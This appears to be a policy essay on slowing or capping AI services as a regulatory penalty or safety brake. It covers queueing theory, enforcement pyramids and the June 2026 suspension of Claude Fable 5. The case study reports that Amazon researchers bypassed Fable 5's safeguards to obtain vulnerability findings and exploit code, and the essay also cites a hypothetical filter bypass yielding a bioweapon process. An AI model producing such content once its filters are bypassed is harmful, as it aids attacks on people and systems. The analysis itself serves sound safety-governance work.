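# Imposed delay as a sanction and safety brake for AI services

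## What it means to slow an AI service on purpose

Imposed delay means deliberately slowing a service or capping how much of it people can use. Internet providers do this to some heavy users, some stock exchanges delay incoming orders, and bank supervisors do something close to it when they forbid a bank to grow. Governments have far less experience doing it to AI services. An authority that wants to restrain an AI company can usually fine it or shut off its service, but it is not obvious what the authority could do between those two.

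Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the ceiling for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model and then request measures. Under *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk), it may ask a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article does not list slowing the model down, and it leaves open whether an order to do so would count as reducing a risk or restricting the model.

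The case for a milder measure than a shutdown is that shutdowns hurt bystanders. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework by O'Brien, Ee and Williams for pulling back AI models already in use, warns that a shutdown can break the applications customers have built on a model and drive those customers to competitors. O'Brien and colleagues also worry that companies will grow less willing to pull a model as more customers depend on it. These concerns became a practical problem in June 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 was suspended.

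Most evidence on how imposed delay works comes from exchanges, internet services and banks rather than AI. AI providers limit their own customers for billing, to prevent abuse and to share scarce capacity, but this is quite different from a government ordering a provider to slow down.

### How a hosted AI service answers a request

Most people use the strongest AI models as hosted services. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the user's software sends it requests over the internet. The provider first checks whether the account is over its limits, and refuses the request if it is. Otherwise the request goes to a server, where it may have to queue.

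*An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) describes how a server answers a prompt. The server reads the whole prompt and stores the intermediate results. It then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes another pass through the model. Engineers call this process inference, which means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. To use its chips efficiently, the server works on many requests in the same pass and lets a new request join whenever an old one finishes.

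Sharing passes in this way affects latency and throughput differently, though people often call both "speed". Latency is the time between a request and its answer, and throughput is the amount of work the service completes per unit of time. In Ramani and Tantawi's model, a pass that serves X requests takes α + Xδ, where α is a fixed overhead and δ is the extra time that each request adds. Suppose α is ten times δ. A pass for one request then takes 11 units of time, and a pass for ten requests takes 20. Each user waits almost twice as long, but the server completes about five and a half times as many requests per unit of time.

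### Five ways to hold a service back

An authority could order a slowdown at several points in this process, and what it gets depends on which one it picks.

| Form | What the authority sets | What it holds back | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added latency | A minimum wait for each answer | The pace of any one chain of work | The number of requests running side by side |
| Rate limit | A ceiling on requests or output per user, account or service in a given period | Bursts and heavy use | The speed of each answer below the ceiling |
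| Total quota | A ceiling on everything the service produces in, say, a month | Overall volume | Timing: customers can use up the quota at full speed |
| Reduced computing power | Fewer or slower chips for the service | Throughput and, under load, latency too | The provider's choice of whom to serve first |
| Growth cap | A ceiling on new customers or total size | Expansion | Existing business |

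Throttling is the everyday word for slowing a service or reducing its capacity while keeping it available, and it covers everything in the table except the growth cap. *Deployment Corrections* divides the ceilings further, into separate caps on prompts, the calls a model makes to other software, end users, and the applications that developers can build on a model.

Rate limits need the least new engineering of the five. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, defines them as quotas on requests, tokens or computing for each organisation, user or key, and found them in production at all four large providers examined. Providers can change how much AI work customers can do by changing the quota, without building anything. But a customer who opens ten accounts may get ten allowances, which is known as account splitting, so a limit per account restrains total volume only if the provider can tell who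 its customers are.

### Why a longer wait need not mean less work

Added latency looks like the most direct way to slow a service. How much it reduces the total amount of work is a different matter, and a theorem from the study of queues explains why. Little's law states that

requests in progress = arrival rate × time per request

where each term is an average. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains it with a supermarket. Add up all the hours that customers spend in the shop during a day. Divide the sum by the length of the day and the result is the average number of people inside; divide it by the number of customers and the result is the average visit. Both averages come from the same pile of hours, so they have to fit together. The order in which the shop serves people makes no difference.

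Suppose 1,000 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks in many steps, each make one 10-second call after another without pause. The service completes 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 calls a second. If an authority orders 10 extra seconds on every call, the rate falls to 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50, and the order appears to have halved the work. But the operator can bring the rate back to 100 by starting another 1,000 agents. The extra agents cost something to run, but the provider's chips have room for them if it holds each request for 10 seconds before working on it.

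Added latency works best on such agents because they never pause between requests. *LLMRunner* (Upadhyaya and Mishra, 2026) models users who wait for each answer, think, and then send the next request, so the request rate is the number of users divided by the sum of response time and thinking time. If 1,000 people each spend 50 seconds reading and thinking between 10-second answers, together they send about 17 requests a second. Making each answer take ten seconds longer reduces that to about 14. When requests come from a large public who write whenever they need something, the delay may not reduce the volume at all, and more requests are in progress at any moment.

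Added latency is effective against work whose steps must happen in order. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives the expected time for sequential steps as the sum of their times, and for parallel steps as the time of the slowest one. An agent that makes 50 calls of 10 seconds, each building on the last, needs 500 seconds. Adding 10 seconds to each call raises that to 1,000, and using more accounts won't shorten it. If the 50 calls are independent, the agent can send them all at once, and the same delay only raises the total from 10 seconds to 20.

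Even sequential work slows proportionally less than the model calls do, because agents also spend time running code, loading web pages and searching. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured ten agent applications and found that in five of them, tools and their environments accounted for at least as much of the waiting as the model. If an agent spends 10 seconds on the model and 10 on a tool at each step, adding 10 seconds to each model call doubles the time spent on the model but lengthens the task by only half.

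A slower AI service may produce more output in total, because providers normally give up some throughput so that users see the first words of an answer quickly. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this tradeoff by running one model on one eight-chip server, with long prompts and agents that sent each new request immediately. The server produced 2,050 tokens a second under the tightest limit on waiting and 5,130 with no limit. That gap overstates what a real provider would gain, since a setting nearer to ordinary practice already gave 4,260, and the difference almost vanished with traffic that resembled human use. But a provider ordered to answer more slowly could recover some of its loss by processing more requests at once on each server. An authority that wants to limit total output would therefore need to impose a quota or reduce the provider's computing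 power, while added latency would work better for slowing an agent on a long task.

### A penalty or a brake

A government might impose exactly the same slowdown for two quite different reasons, and the legal and practical requirements change with the reason.

A sanction is a burden that an authority imposes because somebody broke a rule, either to deter breaches or to get the breach corrected. It therefore requires a finding that the provider broke the rule, and it should end when a fixed term runs out or when the provider has corrected the breach. A slowdown imposed as a sanction would sit somewhere in the middle of the enforcement pyramid, a series of responses that regulators escalate from mild to severe.

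A safety brake limits harm while people examine a danger, whether or not anyone is at fault. Credible signs of danger must be enough to trigger it, because an authority that waits for proof will often act too late. The brake should end with the examination, when the danger turns out to be small, someone fixes it, or the authority moves to a lasting measure based on firmer evidence.

European law already allows restrictions without fault. Under *Article 82*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a high-risk AI system that complies with the Act can still be subject to corrective measures if it presents a risk, though the main requirements for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027. The Act also lets national authorities provisionally restrict or withdraw a system. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, an authority that does so must tell the Commission and the other member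 states what non-compliance it alleges, what the operator argues and how long the measure will last.

Duration matters most. A safety brake with no end date becomes a penalty that nobody had to justify. Lifting a sanction just because the immediate danger has passed is also a mistake, because the provider learns that breaking the rule has little consequence.

### When a slowdown is proportionate

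Courts in Europe generally ask whether a restriction is proportionate. Magna Carta already required fines to match the degree of the offence, as Lord Reed, President of the UK Supreme Court, notes in his lecture *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality* (Reed 2026). The modern test grew out of German administrative law and usually has three parts. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it can help to achieve its aim; necessary, meaning that no gentler measure would do; and not excessive for what it achieves. In a case about government sanctions, the UK Supreme Court used a version in which the court first asks whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right. For financial charges on businesses, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Schräder* (1989) that an authority with several appropriate measures to choose from must take the least onerous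 (quoted in *Principle of Proportionality*, Max-EuP 2012).

Imposed delay looks attractive when an authority has to show that its intervention is necessary. If slowing a service would contain a danger, an authority that switches the service off will struggle to argue that nothing gentler was available. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), by Ma and colleagues, makes a similar point about chips: not every threat calls for a complete halt, and a halt also stops unrelated work on the same machines. But the same reasoning can count against a slowdown. If twenty accounts are causing the trouble, blocking them is gentler than making every customer wait.

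Suitability is the harder part, and it is easy to skip because a slowdown seems mild. Even a mild measure is unsuitable if it cannot reduce the harm, so the first step is to establish whether the harm depends on volume or speed.

Some harms depend on how fast a service responds. A thief with a stolen access key can copy a database only as fast as the system will answer, so *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification by Zhu and colleagues for connecting AI agents to other software, caps the requests that each key can make. *Deployment Corrections* describes an invented scenario in which a company raises its hourly limit on prompts. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and political groups use them to run a large campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers such as emergency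 services, and lifts it some months later, after it has identified the culprits and tightened its monitoring. The restored limit is a reasonably convincing safety brake, because a campaign of that kind needs thousands of messages.

In a second scenario from the same framework, users get around a model's filters and obtain, among other things, a process for developing airborne rabies. Delaying the response by two hours would hardly help, because a single answer is enough to do the damage. The company in the scenario removes the model altogether.

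The two kinds of harm are harder to tell apart when a dangerous answer takes many attempts to extract. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 gets past a filter and an attacker can make 1,000 attempts a day. The attacker will succeed after about ten days on average. A cap of 100 attempts a day raises the average to about 100 days, provided the attacker cannot split the work among accounts. This gives the provider more time to notice the weakness and repair the filter, but the cap no longer helps once the attacker has the answer.

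## How escalating penalties are meant to work

Even when a slowdown can reduce a harm, a regulator needs to know what to try before it and what to do if the company ignores it. The most influential answer is the enforcement pyramid, which *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) recommended to regulators of every kind. The regulator begins with persuasion, gets tougher with firms that refuse to cooperate, and eases off once they comply.

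In the main example in Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation*, an inspector first tries to persuade a firm to obey the rules. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then closes the plant or suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes the licence. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid because they expected most cases to end near the bottom. They cared more about the shape than the steps, which would differ between industries. Imposed delay is not one of their steps, but it would fit between the fine and the suspension. Some schemes that send escalating warnings for copyright infringement have included slowing the subscriber's internet connection.

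Starting mildly saves money, since a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. It also avoids insulting people who meant to obey anyway. *Responsive Regulation* cites an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey too, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5 percent was credible.

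The severe sanction at the top is supposed to make the mild steps work, because firms listen more carefully to an inspector who could close them down. An earlier survey of 96 Australian regulators found a group that had enormous powers, such as the power to take over banks or stop production on oil rigs, but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call these regulators "benign big guns". The survey could not measure how well the regulators achieved their goals, so the idea that big powers make gentle regulation effective remained a theory.

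### Why a firm might cooperate

Under tit-for-tat, the regulator answers cooperation with cooperation and evasion with punishment. The argument for it comes from a game that Ayres and Braithwaite took from the political scientist John Scholz. In the game, a factory that emits sulphur can comply with the purpose of the pollution rules or evade them. The regulator can persuade, overlooking technical violations, or punish, insisting on every detail. Each cell shows the sulphur removed in a year, followed by the firm's costs.

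| | Regulator persuades | Regulator punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

If the firm and the regulator play only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes 25 more tons by punishing, whatever the other does. So the firm evades, the regulator punishes, and 75 tons are removed at a cost of $3 million, though both would have preferred 100 tons at $2 million.

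The regulator and the firm can avoid this outcome if they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the regulator persuades in the first year and afterwards copies whatever the firm did the year before. A firm that evades once saves $1 million that year, but the regulator punishes it the next year, when going back to complying costs it $4 million instead of $2 million. Evading once therefore pays only if the firm values next year's money at less than half of this year's. Evading every year has the same break-even point, because the firm saves $1 million in the first year and then pays an extra $1 million every year after that.

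Ending the punishment once the firm returns to compliance matters as much as imposing it. If the regulator kept punishing the firm after that, the firm would pay $4 million a year for complying and $3 million for evading, so it would have no financial reason to reform.

### When the only strong sanction is too strong

A regulator whose only strong sanction is a drastic one may have little influence over ordinary offences, because firms do not expect it to use that sanction. *Responsive Regulation* gives the example of taking a television station off the air, which a regulator could justify only for the most extraordinary offences, so the threat does little to deter ordinary ones. This is the problem of the missing middle, where the law offers a sanction that is too weak and one that is too strong, but nothing in between.

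Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate the problem of having too few penalties with five offences, A to E, in order of seriousness. The regulator has only two penalties, which the public considers right for C and D. It cannot acceptably punish A or B at all, and has nothing severe enough for E. More steps would solve the problem, and Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, calls a hierarchy of lesser sanctions crucial for regulators that have severe penalties available.

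The best argument for imposed delay as a sanction is that it gives regulators an option between fining an AI provider and switching off a service on which thousands of businesses rely. Slowdowns come in any size, so a regulator could cut a service's capacity by 5 percent, then 10, then 20, and reverse each cut when the provider complied. A cut in capacity also restrains a provider that ignores financial incentives, as long as someone enforces it. *Responsive Regulation* recommends incapacitating sanctions for such firms.

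However, usually only the provider's own engineers can carry out the slowdown. The book borrows an idea from research on cartels to address this. A regulator can get a firm to help with its own punishment if helping ends the punishment sooner and refusing leads to something worse. A provider ordered to slow down would therefore need to believe that the regulator would suspend the service if it refused, so regulators still need the power to suspend a service even if they can also impose delays.

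### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of the size of penalties in 1968. A threat deters a firm that thinks only about money if

penalty × chance of detection > gain from the breach

To deter a breach that brings in $20 million, the penalty must exceed $40 million if the firm has a 50 percent chance of getting caught, or $200 million if the chance is 10 percent. A regulator can get the same deterrence by improving detection or by raising the penalty, up to the legal maximum. The EU AI Act caps fines for smaller providers at €15 million, so a fine alone cannot outweigh a gain of €20 million even if detection is certain.

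This is harder to apply to a slowdown. Suppose an AI service earns $4 million a day and a slowdown cuts that by a tenth. The provider loses $400,000 a day, so the slowdown must last 100 days to cost it $40 million. A regulator knows exactly how large a fine is, but would have to guess how many customers a slowdown will drive away.

The problem is worse if the slowdown ends as soon as the provider corrects the breach. A provider that corrects it after ten days loses $4 million. With a 50 percent chance of detection, its expected loss is $2 million, against a gain of $20 million from the breach. Such a slowdown gives the provider good reason to correct a breach quickly but little reason to avoid one. To deter breaches, the regulator would have to add a fine, take away the gain or set a minimum term for the slowdown.

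Becker's condition is only a starting point, because it assumes that firms calculate. In *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) question the common belief that higher sanctions automatically bring more compliance. Regulators also face practical limits. In *Making Things Stick*, a survey of research on environmental enforcement, Heyes (1998) lists poor information, constraints on penalties and firms' efforts to evade.

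### What happened in practice

Researchers have rarely tested the theory of responsive regulation as a whole. *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) did so by asking Australian businesses how the competition regulator had treated them during investigations and how they had reacted. The regulator seldom used tit-for-tat. When it did, there was a little evidence that this changed firms' behaviour and none that it changed their attitudes. A restorative style, in which the regulator tries to repair harm through dialogue, was linked to better attitudes but not to better behaviour. These results only weakly support the pyramid, although the rare use of tit-for-tat makes the strategy hard to test.

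The same survey produced a more encouraging result. It went to 2,321 of Australia's largest businesses, and 999 replied in 2004 and 2005, shortly after the departure of the regulator's chairman, Allan Fels, who was known for publicising its cases aggressively. *The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011) reports that 46 percent of the firms saw the regulator as threatening, 35 percent as unthreatening, and 19 percent as both tough and fair.

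Firms that felt unthreatened reported doing less to manage compliance than firms that felt threatened. Firms that saw the regulator as tough and fair reported doing about as much as the threatened firms, and they also had a stronger sense of duty to obey the law and less desire to resist the regulator. This is roughly what Ayres and Braithwaite would have predicted. But only one person answered for each firm, and firms may think better of their regulator because they take compliance seriously. A firm's resources were also more closely related to its compliance work than any of its opinions were. The three categories of firm, together with factors such as size and resources, explained only 2 to 6 percent of the variation in attitudes.

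Tax authorities have also tried the pyramid, and the Australian Taxation Office built its compliance model on it. *Enhanced enforcement outcomes through a responsive regulation approach to sales tax enforcement* (2017) describes a quasi-experiment (a comparison without full random assignment) on businesses that had evaded sales tax or kept the tax they collected. Officials worked closely with these businesses and delayed harsher measures for those that cooperated and tried to return to compliance. The study reported better enforcement outcomes, but the businesses received both closer attention and deferred punishment, so it is hard to know how much the threat of escalation contributed.

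Supporters and critics interpret the wider evidence differently. *Responsive regulation*, a page on John Braithwaite's website, lists several studies as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of ways to deter corporate crime. Etienne, looking back after twenty years, pointed to several studies in which firms failed to recognise that the regulator meant well. The same warning letter may seem routine to one firm and hostile to another. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, notes that gradual escalation has proved difficult to carry out, and suggests that practitioners like the pyramid partly because it justifies the professional freedom they already want.

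There is a fairly good case for credible threats but a weaker one for raising penalties step by step. A government that added the power to impose delays would be relying mainly on theory.

### Where the pyramid breaks down

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, collected the main objections and compared them with their research on Britain's environment department, where they conducted fifty interviews. One practical objection is that regulators and firms may not meet often enough. In Scholz's game, evading once saves a firm $1 million but costs it $2 million in the next round. If the chance of a next round is only 40 percent, the expected cost is $800,000, so evasion pays. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion will fail against a firm that cares only about profit and expects a single encounter. They doubt that governments can afford to punish every such firm,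 and would reserve automatic punishment for the most serious offences.

Baldwin and Black argue that when a risk is potentially catastrophic, it may make no sense to start with a friendly conversation and escalate, and the regulator may have to use its strongest powers at once. If an AI model was already helping someone prepare an attack, a slowdown in the middle of the pyramid would come too late, so a safety brake has to be available without a warning letter or fine first.

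Baldwin and Black report the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that the pyramid can be unfair because it bases the penalty on how cooperative a firm is. A firm that causes widespread harm and apologises may be punished more lightly than one that commits a minor breach and argues about it, which fits badly with the principle of proportionality. Guidelines could limit how far a regulator may escalate for each kind of breach, though Baldwin and Black warn that they can make enforcement bureaucratic and inflexible.

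Close and friendly relationships may also lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. *Responsive Regulation* models this by giving the regulator some concern for the firm's payoff. Suppose, using simpler numbers than Scholz's, that evading a lenient regulator is worth 4 points to the firm and 1 to the regulator, and that punished evasion is worth 2 to each. An independent regulator punishes, because 2 is more than 1. If the regulator instead gives the firm's payoff a weight of *w* and its own a weight of 1 − *w*, leniency is worth (1 − *w*) × 1 + *w* × 4 = 1 + 3*w* to it, while punishment is still worth 2. Once *w* exceeds one third, leniency is worth more, so the regulator stops punishing and the firm can evade indefinitely.

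Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group, that would see the same information as the regulator and could take enforcement action itself. Critics reply that such groups may become shadow regulators or cause gridlock. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, reports a deeper criticism by Tombs and Whyte, who think that negotiating over compliance hides a real conflict between business and the public interest. Parker replies that other outsiders, including customers, banks and campaigners, can put pressure on a firm where a regulator has too little power.

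Baldwin and Black would keep responsive regulation but have regulators respond to more than a firm's compliance. Regulators would also consider the firm's attitudes, the institutions around the regulator, how different tools interact, the regulator's own results, and changes in any of these. They give the example of sea fishing, where inspectors could check only a small share of boats and fishermen widely under-reported their catches, so no sequence of penalties could work properly until the regulator found out who was breaking the rules. A limit on an AI service has the same weakness if the regulator cannot measure how much the service is doing.

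### A speed limit for risky technology

A regulator that fears a new technology may want to slow its growth before anyone has broken a rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model this problem mathematically in *Technology Speed Limits*. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, for example by deploying it more widely. The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at the start. People learn by scaling it up and by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. Scaling up to learn is risky because it can't be undone, while waiting postpones the benefits if the technology turns out to be good.

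The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society is. Koh and Sanguanmoo write the firm's payoff as *u* = *g*(*v*), where *v* is society's payoff and *g* is an increasing convex function with *g*(0) = 0. This means the firm gives gains more weight relative to losses than society does, perhaps because it keeps a large share of the profits while other people bear some of the harm. Suppose an expansion is worth +10 to society if the technology is good and −10 if it is bad. For the firm, the corresponding payoffs are +20 and −10. Society should expand only if the probability that the technology is good is above one half, but the firm wants to expand whenever it is above one third.

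An adaptive speed limit caps the scale of the technology in each period. The firm pays nothing at or below the cap and cannot exceed it. The regulator sets each cap using what it has learned so far, so growth can speed up after good news and stop after bad news. It finds the right caps by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in control.

The first theorem shows that this speed limit gives society the best possible worst-case result when the regulator does not know what extra information the firm has, even if the regulator is also unsure how risk-loving the firm is. No policy can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by steering the technology itself, because the firm might know nothing extra. The speed limit guarantees at least that much. If the firm expands up to the cap, it follows the path the regulator would have chosen. If it stops short, it must have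 seen a reason for caution, and anything too risky for the firm is also too risky for society. In the numerical example, a firm that declines to expand must put the chance that the technology is good below one third, and society would want to stop at anything below one half. Much of the proof extends this reasoning to firms that hold back now to learn more later.

The second theorem concerns whether a regulator would have reason to change the rules partway through. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this speed limit is the only time-consistent policy among those with the best worst-case guarantee against unknown information and preferences. Time-consistent here means that the regulator could never switch to a policy that did at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. A government could therefore use the limit without having to convince anyone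 that it will keep it. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that the results also hold for a technology that people can make safer over time, provided that this does not get easier at larger scales.

These results concern the pace of risky progress, not penalties. The model represents the cap as an infinite charge for exceeding it, so no firm exceeds it and the model does not need to cover detection or the size of fines. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them. If a firm could secretly exceed the cap, the regulator would again need Becker's condition to hold. Unlike the pyramid, which depends on how the firm behaves, the cap depends on what the regulator learns about the technology. It is therefore a safety brake that would apply even to a perfectly obedient firm.

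Scale can never fall in the model, so the regulator can stop further growth but cannot throttle a running service and later restore it. Among the ways to hold back an AI service, this brake most closely resembles a growth cap that the regulator revises as evidence comes in.

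## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model, and within hours nobody could use it. The government restrained the model through this ban rather than by capping its growth or slowing it down.

Anthropic had released the model in two versions on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters that blocked many requests about cybersecurity.

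A week earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show them new models up to 30 days before release (S&P Global, 2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the Fable release several times and heard no objection (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

The objections came two days after the release. Amazon researchers had found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On the evening of 11 June and the next morning, Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials, who then spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard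 Lutnick barring foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

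### A licence requirement that worked as a shutdown

Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. He did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off. The bureau had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that they also do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

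In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans and applied for licences to serve everyone else. But the requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply.

The legal basis was questionable. One of the two provisions that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the licence requirement applied to every foreign person in the world. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) calls this unprecedented. Commerce also treated the use of a model as an export, although a user receives only answers to prompts, not the model itself. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) nevertheless finds the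 authority plausible, because a dangerous answer might itself count as controlled technology.

Commerce's letter set no limit on speed or volume, and it was to stay in force until Commerce sent another. On 18 June, two House members from each party asked what criteria Commerce would use to lift the requirement, who would decide, and whether other models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Regulators should answer those questions on the day they impose a safety brake.

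### Two accounts of the danger

The government said that the risk was serious and that Anthropic was uncooperative. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, wrote that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable 5's guardrails. Officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and by Sacks's account Amodei refused. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks warning of the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to an unnamed source in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026).

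Anthropic disputed most of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a fair and transparent process set out in law. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cited a source close to the company, who said officials had first asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without giving details, and denied that it had refused to fix anything.

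Anthropic then tried weaker models on the cases in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders reached similar conclusions. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* describes the capabilities in Amazon's report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

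The government's case is more convincing if officials were worried about the next bypass. Amazon had got past the filters within days of the launch, and somebody else might soon get much further. CyberScoop reports that officials thought such bypasses were imminent. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities.

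Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with danger. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that some complained Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit their models if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. A restriction meant to show companies this is a sanction, and it is hard to justify sanctioning a company for not following a voluntary process.

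### What the outage cost, and where users went

Legion, a US startup that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion said it had instantly lost a tool central to its development work, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Other businesses had to find any software that called the models automatically and disable or reroute it.

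The outage also hurt people who defend computer systems. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic later warned investors that the government could do the same again and that this could seriously damage the company's reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days when it was suspended, so few businesses can have depended on it. Suspending a model that customers had used for a year would probably do far more harm.

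The best evidence of where users went comes from OpenRouter, a gateway through which developers reach many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) gives each company's share of the prompt tokens it handled:

| Week in June | Anthropic | OpenAI | Z.ai (GLM models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before Fable 5 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 0% |
| 9–15, release and suspension | 20.7% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
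| 23–29 | 17.6% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points from its peak, but only 1.5 points from the week before Fable 5 launched. Z.ai gained the most, but it released a strong new model, GLM-5.2, during the suspension and would probably have gained users anyway. Its rise was also smaller than it looks, since an older GLM model already had about 2 percent, judging by the daily figures in the same analysis. Customers who went back to Claude Opus 4.8 still count as Anthropic's, so the table does not show how many people used the older model while they waited.

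### The terms of return

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic trained it to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, which it blocks in over 99 percent of cases. When it does, users get a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

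Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a common industry safety standard. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

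Until 7 July, subscribers could spend only half of their weekly usage allowance on Fable 5. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes Anthropic's original plan to remove the model from subscriptions to concerns about computing capacity, so the limit may not have been a safety brake, although it looks like one.

### Would a slowdown have been enough?

Slowing Fable 5 down would not have satisfied Commerce's order, because even a single answer to a foreign user required a licence, however long the user waited for it. To impose anything between a request and a shutdown, Commerce would have needed a different power, or perhaps a licence with a usage cap. But officials were negotiating with Anthropic for hours before the letter arrived, and they could have asked for a cap then. AI providers already run rate limits, so Anthropic could probably have tightened its own within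 the 90 minutes that officials reportedly gave it.

A tight rate limit would have reduced large-scale misuse. If searching one program for vulnerabilities takes 200 requests, an account limited to 2,000 requests a day can search ten programs a day, and an account limited to 200 can search one. The lower limit would hamper a criminal who scans the internet for weak targets, but an attacker who wants to break into one particular company may need to search only one program. The limit would be harder on defenders, who have to search all of their software, while an attacker needs only one flaw.

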